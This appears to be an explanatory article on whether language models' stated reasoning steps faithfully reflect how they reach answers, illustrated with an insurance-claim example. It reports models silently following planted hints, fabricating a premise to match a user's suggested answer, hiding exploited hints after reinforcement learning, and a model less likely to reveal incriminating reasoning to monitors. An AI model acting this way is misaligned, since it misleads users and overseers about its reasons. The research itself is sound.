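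Lanham and colleagues also tested whether steps help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing them made little difference, so their exact wording did not seem to encode hidden information.

They added that a rationale written after the model has settled on its answer may still be faithful, and that a rationale the model does rely on may be unfaithful. They found that larger models usually relied less on their stated steps. Their model is much less capable than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

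### When two steps support the same claim

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the rationales of 16 newer models. *Necessity* is how often removing a step changed the answer, and *sufficiency* is how often a single step was enough to recover the answer. The table gives some of their results on school mathematics, in percentages.

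| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |

Kimi answered only 2% of these questions correctly without steps and 96% with them, so the steps as a whole clearly mattered. Removing one step may leave the answer unchanged because another step supports the same claim.

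S3 and S4 show how this can happen, since both support the claim that the leak was sudden. In the following invented test, we remove one or both of them, along with the evidence they use, and have the model write the later steps again. The table gives the advice we would expect from three models.

| Steps left in | Model that uses either S3 or S4 | Model that uses only S3 | Model that follows the manager's remark |
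|---|---|---|---|
| S3 and S4 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| S3 only | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| S4 only | Pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Neither | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

When two steps support the same claim, removing one at a time cannot distinguish a model that can use either step from one that ignores both, because the answer stays the same in each case. Removing both steps together should change the answer only if the model uses them. Six steps give 64 possible combinations of steps to remove, but a checker that has already identified which steps support the same claim needs to try only a few.

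If a model can use either step, even this test doesn't show which one it used originally, because it may have used S4 only after S3 was removed.

Another of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments fits the redundancy explanation. They wrote 100 reviews with a single cue to the reviewer's opinion and 100 with conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Steps about a single cue probably repeat one another, while steps about conflicting cues can't replace each other. Necessity was higher with conflicting cues for three models, rising from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. For a fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, it was 100% with a single cue and 99% with conflicting cues.

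Redundancy seems to be common in mathematics too. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, for four models, over 90% of steps could be deleted one at a time without changing the answer. However, a separate judge model gave those answers after reading the remaining steps, so the result measures redundancy in the text and doesn't show which steps the original model used.

### Editing activations instead of text

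Another objection is that edited text is unnatural input. If S4 contains the right statistics but an unexplained 40%, the model may silently correct the figure or react to the inconsistency in some other way. Either way, the test measures how the model handles unnatural text, which may differ from how it reached its original answer.

Truncation lessens this problem because it adds no false text, as *LIFT* notes, but it still makes the model answer in the middle of an argument. Resampling uses only text that the model would write.

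Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text alone and changed the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each piece of text as it passes through its layers. Their puzzles consist of invented facts of the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to link between two and six of them. The method, called activation patching, works as follows:

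1. The model solves a puzzle and states the result of each lookup as a step.
2. The researchers change one fact so that one step should have a different result. They run the model again and store its activations at the place where it states that result.
3. They return to the original run and substitute the stored activations at the matching step.
4. They count the step as used only if the model then gives the particular final answer that the changed result implies.

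With Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, compared with about 11% when the researchers patched a random place. Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. The gap between the two methods was 20.2 percentage points on puzzles with two lookups but only 6.6 on those with six. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the puzzles grew longer: 68.4% of steps passed on puzzles with two lookups and 29.7% on those with six.

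Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their steps. They may be right, but part of the gap between text editing and patching could come from the patching itself. Patching the underlying fact in the puzzle should have been enough to change the answer, but it did so in only 83% of cases. Patching therefore could not have matched the 88.2% from text editing, even if the model had used every step.

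The evidence also comes from two small models on artificial puzzles where the answer requires every lookup, so redundancy hardly arises. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) proposes another alternative, intervening on the model's parameters and measuring the change in its confidence in the answer.

### The point at which the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used truncation to find when a model's answer becomes fixed. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence of the reasoning, they forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence.

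Confidence tended to jump rather than climb steadily. In gpt-oss-20b's rationales, the largest increase from one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the *commitment boundary*. On average, gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the questions. After the boundary, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but the answer they gave when forced to give one rarely changed.

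The researchers then corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. When they changed half the numbers, the rates were 27% and 72%.

This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they corrupted the earlier part, they also cut everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the errors. The later text also had some effect on the answer, since corrupting half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

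They also kept only rationales that had turned a wrong answer into a right one with a large gain in confidence, so the figures exclude questions the model could answer immediately. They caution that the later steps may have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

The boundary also depends on the order of the steps. If the answer from the insurer's model became fixed at S3, S4 would fall after the boundary and appear to have no effect, even if S4 would have been enough to fix the answer if it had come first.

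### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

People who read a rationale usually assume that they can see which steps were important. Du and colleagues tested this by comparing judged importance with importance measured by resampling. They had Qwen3 models solve 180 mathematics problems ten times each. From each point between steps, the model finished the solution 50 times, and they counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is its *advantage*:

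advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

A step counted as consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 0.1. In the main test set, only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential.

In one solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of a point. Although the two remarks look equally important, only the second had an effect. It led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

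Model judges that rated the steps from the text did better than chance, but the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues also trained models for this task. Of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked in the top 0.5% for importance, 55–60% were consequential when the solution was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right.

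The result for wrong solutions may be better simply because models without a thinking mode often invented a wrong answer in the last line, which is easy to spot. When the answer is right, the fact that a step seems key to the argument is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

### Reliance on steps that the rationale does not cite

Liu and colleagues, who define a step's premises as a minimal set that is enough to derive it, also measure whether a model relies on those premises or on something else. Let A be a step, σ its premises and R the other earlier steps. They compare two quantities:

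D₂ = I(A; σ | q)

D₁ = I(A; R | q, σ)

The letter I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. D₂ measures how much the premises help the model predict the step, given the query. D₁ measures how much the other steps still help once the model has the premises. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), so it is 0 if the model relies only on the premises the meaning of the step requires.

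To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. The score for the answer rose from 0.031 to 0.050 on one set of mathematics problems, from 0.029 to 0.062 on a harder set, and from 0.055 to 0.077 on questions that combine several facts. When they instead secretly gave the model an outline of the reasoning, the score for the whole rationale rose from 0.260 to 0.328 on the questions that combine facts, but only from 0.177 to 0.189 on the first mathematics set. These scores rose as expected, though some increases were small. The scores were not consistently related to whether the answers were correct.

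The insurance rationale shows two difficulties. Both quantities take the query as given, so they measure reliance on earlier steps but not on the query. If the manager's remark in the query determined the advice, both quantities would be close to zero, and their ratio would mean little.

The other difficulty is that premises can be redundant. S3 and S4 each support "sudden", so the minimal premises of S6 could include either one. If the language model that maps the premises picks S3, any reliance on S4 counts as unfaithful, even though the rationale states S4.

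### From decodable information to causal influence

Some researchers look for faithfulness inside the model. A fact is *decodable* if a simple program can predict it from the model's activations. For example, a program might recover "86%" from the activations over S4. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, arrange the possible tests as a ladder:

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
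|---|---|---|
| Check the model's claim | The claim is right | The model may have made up its reasons afterwards |
| Decode the claim from activations over the rationale | The information is present there | The model may not use it |
| Swap in text that supports a different claim | The decoded claim follows the text | The program may be recognising stock phrases |
| Patch the activations | They influence the model's claim | The result needs a suitable comparison |

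Even a pass on the last test doesn't establish that the explanation in words is accurate, so they also read what the models wrote.

In one study, researchers trained small models so that an outside checker's verdict could be decoded from the rationale. In an artificial task, patching the rationale's activations changed the model's claim in 73–89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without this training. Both kinds of model could make correct claims, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

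In a task about computer code, the correct properties of each program could be decoded 98.6% of the time, but the explanations were usually wrong. For example, one model correctly labelled a list-sorting program's running time as growing with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. Of the explanations the researchers reviewed, only about 18% gave the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

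The training data partly caused this failure by deliberately pairing the code with explanations of other programs, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models make such mistakes. But it does show that an explanation can be unfaithful even when the relevant information is decodable from the model's activations. Giving the decodability training up to 10,000 times more weight didn't improve the explanations, because that training acts on the activations and not on the words the model produces.

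### Tests suited to each kind of step

A good intervention changes what the step's support depends on, which varies by type of step. The table gives invented tests for the insurance rationale and reports no results. Each test is paired with a change that should make no difference, to check whether the model reacts even to irrelevant edits.

| Step | Change that should matter | Change that should not matter |
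|---|---|---|
| S2 (deductive) | The customer claimed on 7 April | The customer claimed on 29 March |
| S3 (defeasible) | The plumber came after the repair | The plumber came in a white van |
| S4 (probabilistic) | The damp reading occurs in 20% of sudden leaks and 80% of gradual ones | "86%" becomes "odds of 6 to 1" |
| S5 (analogical) | The insurer paid for the hose under the heading for appliances | The hose was white |

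The change to S2 should reverse the advice immediately, because no other step can make up for a late claim.

Swapping the likelihoods in S4 gives

P(sudden) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.273.

If the advice depends on S4 alone, S6 should no longer treat the leak as sudden, and the model should stop advising payment. But S3 may still support "sudden". If a plumber's report multiplies the odds by three, as assumed earlier, the probability that the leak was sudden would rise from 27% back to about 53%. A model that used both steps properly might then advise payment or might not. To test S4, we should therefore first remove S3 and the plumber's report.

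The same applies to S3. With S4 in place, the late visit leaves the leak 86% likely to have been sudden, so the advice may reasonably stay the same. Without S4 and its statistics, the late visit should remove the support for S6. If the model still advises payment, the advice probably came from something other than the stated steps.

The tester also has to decide whether to change only step S4 or the file too. If only S4 changes, the model may correct it using the statistics in the file, so an unchanged answer would not rule out that the model used the step. If both change, a changed answer may come directly from the file. Changing each separately can show which one the answer depends on.

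No published study seems to compare how much answers depend on deductive, defeasible, analogical and probabilistic steps. Du and colleagues do compare steps by their function. When Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly with its thinking mode off, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were most often consequential, while in wrong answers the steps that stated the final answer were. But these functions don't correspond to kinds of inference, because a self-check can be deductive, such as recounting the days, or defeasible, such as asking whether the plumber saw the break. Most of the evidence from 2026 also comes from mathematics, logic and lookup puzzles, so it is a poor guide to how much a model's advice depends on a step like S3 or S5.

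## Testing whether the model reasoned in the way it says

If corrupting S5 changes the insurer's advice, the advice depends on S5. That doesn't show that the model reached S5 by comparing a pipe with a hose. It may already have treated the pipe as a fixture, added the comparison as a reason, and then used the conclusion in S6.

A stricter requirement is that the model drew each conclusion by the kind of inference stated in the step, and held it as strongly as stated. Testing this means identifying the causes of the step as well as its effects.

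### Three failures to look for

The insurance rationale could fail this demand in several ways without a word of it changing:

- S6 is a valid deduction, but the manager's remark had already settled the model on paying, and the model then wrote premises that lead there.
- S5 cites the hose payment, but the model called the pipe a fixture only because "pipe" and "fixture" often occur together in writing about plumbing.
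- S4 states 86%, but the model's activations hold an estimate nearer 60%, and the advice follows that estimate.

To test S6, we can reverse the manager's remark and leave the file unchanged. If the manager writes that the claim looks doubtful, and the model then finds that the leak was gradual, its premises depend on the remark. To test S5, we can change the record so that the insurer refused to pay for the hose because it wasn't a fixture. A model that relies on the precedent should become less willing to call the pipe a fixture, while one that relies on word association should be as willing as before. S4 is harder to test because we need a way to find the other estimate.

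### Hints that change the answer

Most such experiments plant a suggested answer in the question and check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early work. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged using it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

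Young used the same six types on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The experiment had four stages:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases, a judge decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

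The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about 34%. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3%. This low rate suggests that few of the changes with text hints were due to chance.

The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged each text hint, according to two methods of judging.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Acknowledged, key phrases first (%) |
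|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it is this option | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods differ most in the professor's row. The key-phrase method counted any mention of what the professor believed as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. In the other method, Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Models probably often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own analysis.

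The same thing could happen with the manager's remark. A rationale might begin, "The manager thinks this claim looks fine, but the policy has to decide." If the remark determined the advice, that sentence gives a false account of how the model reached it, but a checker that searches for the word "manager" would still pass the rationale.

The rates in both columns depend on the test as well as the model. Neither column is an exact measure, because Young compared the two methods with each other and not with human labels. The methods also rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first by key phrases (98.9%) but seventh by Claude's judgement (68.3%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% by Claude's judgement, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

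Some differences are too large to dismiss, though. With Claude as the judge, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted them. Models acknowledged social cues, such as the professor's opinion, less often than cues that suggested cheating. The manager's remark resembles the professor's opinion. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

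These experiments miss one case that matters to the insurer. If the claim was good anyway, the model may have based its advice on the remark even though it would have given the same advice without it. Young's method counts a hint as influential only when the answer changes, so it would record no influence.

Training can make the problem worse. In *reinforcement learning*, a program rewards the model for good answers, usually regardless of how it reached them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so the model could score about 75% by copying the hints. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often but still rarely mentioned the hint. Young reports a similar finding by Chen and colleagues, whose models mentioned the hints they had learned to exploit less than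 2% of the time.

Experimenters can also put a hint in the model's reasoning instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants thoughts with instructions to leave out something a reader would expect. One includes a mild reason for leaving out Einstein, that pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name, and another includes an extreme reason, hatred of humans. The experiment then tests whether the model will disclose the planted reason. This is useful because the experimenter knows what the reasoning contained and doesn't have to infer it from a changed answer.

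### Working backwards from the answer

Hint experiments infer an influence from the model's behaviour. Researchers can sometimes also trace that influence through the model's activations, as they did in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 6", and mapped how some features strengthen others.

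The model that added 36 and 59 described carrying digits, but it actually used two paths at once. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

The model's description is partly right, since it did work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, but its account of carrying doesn't match what it did. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, asking it for a more careful explanation may only get a closer imitation of those texts.

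The result was more worrying on a harder problem, where the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 but couldn't calculate the cosine directly. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

In the trace, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suppressed these features, 0.8 became less likely. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's steps ended at the new answer instead. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model worked out that the root of 64 is 8 whatever answer the user had suggested.

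The multiplication in the cosine problem is a correct deduction from a premise, 0.8, that the model made up to fit the user's suggested answer. Checking the cosine with a calculator would expose this, because its value is about 0.755 (in radians). But if the user had suggested the correct answer, 3.78, the same backwards method would have given 0.756, and a check of the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Editing the text might not help either, because if we changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3. That would show that the answer depended on the written step, but not how the model had chosen the step.

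The researchers describe these as cases where their method worked. The method often fails to give a satisfactory account, and here it didn't explain why the model attended to the suggestion. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. An insurer that didn't suspect the manager's remark would have a much harder search, although reversing the remark takes only a second prompt.

### Whether an analogy came from a comparison

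Knowing what comparisons look like inside a model helps us recognise a real comparison behind S5. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this with puzzles such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", in which the model must find the relation "author of" and apply it to *1984*.

They first removed puzzles that a model could solve without an analogy. If it completed "*1984* is to" with "George Orwell", it might just be associating the two names, so they discarded that puzzle. They also discarded puzzles when the model couldn't name the books' authors. A checker could adapt the first filter by taking the hose case out of the file and asking the model whether the pipe is a fixture. If it answers yes, it can reach the conclusion without the precedent, though perhaps for a better reason than association.

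Lee and colleagues then blocked information from particular earlier words from reaching the end of the puzzle. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers did much more harm, so the information needed for the answer seems to collect there. They also converted the activations at those words into short descriptions. The descriptions included facts about the person or book whether or not the model solved the puzzle, but included the relation "author of" much less often when it failed.

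Helping the model find the relation repaired some failures. The researchers replaced the first pair with one from a solved puzzle that used the same relation, which corrected 32.3% to 38.4% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. In the remaining failures, the relation may have been available but not reached the place where the model needed it. Copying activations from the second name into the word "as" corrected 25.9% to 38.1% of these. The copying figures are for the best combination of layers, so they are probably optimistic.

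People usually find it easy to apply a relation once they have noticed it, but these models often had trouble both noticing relations and applying them. In S5, a model could therefore represent the right connection between the hose payment and the policy, yet decide about the pipe on some other basis.

The same study includes a test with stories that is closer to comparing precedents. The model read a source story and chose which of two others was analogous to it. One had a similar structure, and the other shared more of its nouns. The researchers measured how well two stories aligned by counting words that were each other's closest match in the model's activations:

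alignment = number of mutual best matches / number of words in the shorter story

The actual count uses tokens, which may be parts of words. In one pair of analogous stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", pairs that correspond in role but not in appearance.

When the model chose correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the superficially similar one, most clearly in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the reverse was true in most layers. A measurement like this might one day show whether the model matched the hose and the pipe by their place in the water supply or only by the word "burst". At present it is only a correlation, because the study did not test whether changing the alignment changes the model's choice. The models were also small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and are now old.

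### Stated probabilities and internal estimates

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares the probabilities that models state with estimates read from their activations. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b played games with a hidden fact, such as which card another player held. The researchers trained *probes*, simple programs that predict the hidden fact from the model's activations, and called a probe's output the model's "internal belief". They separately asked the model to estimate the hidden fact.

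Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations.

This comparison gives the probes some advantage over the stated beliefs, because the researchers trained the probes on the right answers. A probe might therefore be doing some of the inference itself. To test for this, they trained the same kind of simple program on the raw facts of the game. These programs came close to the probes at estimating an opponent's strategy, but did little better than chance at two harder tasks. In those two tasks, at least, the activations seem to contain something the model had computed.

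The researchers also used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to check how the beliefs changed with new evidence. In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones did. Both then followed it less closely. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of the simplest games, and by the third turn of a version of poker and a game about finding an impostor. Llama's internal updates in the simplest games were about the right size at first and too small later. So the errors are in the model's internal updating as well as in its reports.

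The models didn't make full use of their internal beliefs either. In the simplest games, choosing the best move for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Pushing the activations towards a different belief moved the model's choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in those games, but for gpt-oss-20b at poker the rate was near the 50% expected by chance.

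For S4, this leaves three figures that may all differ: the 86% in the text, the estimate in the activations and the probability that the advice implies. A gap between the first two doesn't prove that S4 is unfaithful, because the model may have calculated 86% by writing out Bayes' rule, in which case S4 accurately reports where the figure came from. The failure occurs if the model then bases its advice to the insurer on a different figure.

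We can test whether a model uses the probability it states without seeing its activations. Suppose that paying for a gradual leak would waste £2,000, and that an inspector could settle the cause for certain. If the leak is 86% likely to have been sudden, the expected waste is 14% of £2,000, or £280, so the inspector is worth hiring only for less than that. At 60%, the expected waste is £800. A model that states 86% but recommends an inspector who charges £500 is acting as if the probability were lower. It might just be cautious, so we should vary the price and the loss over several prompts to see whether one probability fits all its choices.

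### What an outsider can read

Tracing features, copying activations and training probes all require access to the model's internals. An insurer that pays for a commercial model usually has only the text it produces, and may not have all of that, because some providers encrypt the reasoning or return only a summary. Henselmans and colleagues, who encountered this in their study of moral dilemmas, warn that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning.

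This makes an omission difficult to interpret. If the manager's remark doesn't appear, the model may never have mentioned it in its reasoning, the summary may have omitted it, or the model may have left it out of the final answer. By a rough keyword count in Young's results, the 12 models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

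Young describes this as systematic suppression, which may be too strong, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and leave out most of the reasoning whether or not there was a hint. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer won't learn about the hint.

Full access to a model's chain of thought may not be enough to verify how it reasoned. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show how often ordinary rationales mislead. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, but it concludes that auditors need methods beyond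 reading the chain of thought.

Future model designs may add to this need. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and let a model do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on how monitorable a chain of thought must remain.

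### Is an honest history necessary?

One could object that the customer needs reasons that justify the decision, not an account of how the model reached its advice. If the leak was sudden, the policy covers it and the claim was in time, the insurer should pay, even if the model would have said so because of the manager's remark. We often assess a human official's stated reasons likewise, without asking what first inclined him towards them.

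Henselmans and colleagues take a similar approach by scoring how well a model can defend its verdict. In their view, someone who makes a controversial choice has to give reasons and let others challenge them. A rationale can meet that standard without describing how the model reached its verdict.

The objection seems right for S2. The claim came 25 days after the customer found the damage, which is on time however the model works internally. The objection is less convincing for S3 and S5, because those steps also depend on what the rationale leaves out. If the model had already settled on paying, it may cite the plumber and omit the old stain, and the steps it does write may all look reasonable. A checker can make up for this by searching the whole file for defeaters, but that is much of the work the rationale was supposed to save.

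The objection also concerns only one claim at a time. Suppose a second customer has an identical leak and file, but the manager remarks that the claim looks doubtful. The model advises refusal and explains that the brown stain points to seepage. Each rationale might survive questioning on its own, but the two customers were treated differently for no reason that either rationale gives. Henselmans and colleagues report that models which defended their moral verdicts well still failed separate tests of coherence. They conclude that a model may be able to defend a verdict without being able to keep it stable.

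A simpler problem is that the insurer may make a false report if it presents the rationale as the model's actual reasons. Models often argue from different grounds in their justifications than in their reasoning, and Henselmans and colleagues warn that people who read only the justifications may overestimate how much weight a model gives to consequences. The insurer could avoid a false report by presenting S1 to S6 as a case for paying and having someone check it against the file. But it couldn't use the rationale to predict the model's advice on next month's claims, because for that it would need to know whether the model responds to the plumber's report or to the manager.
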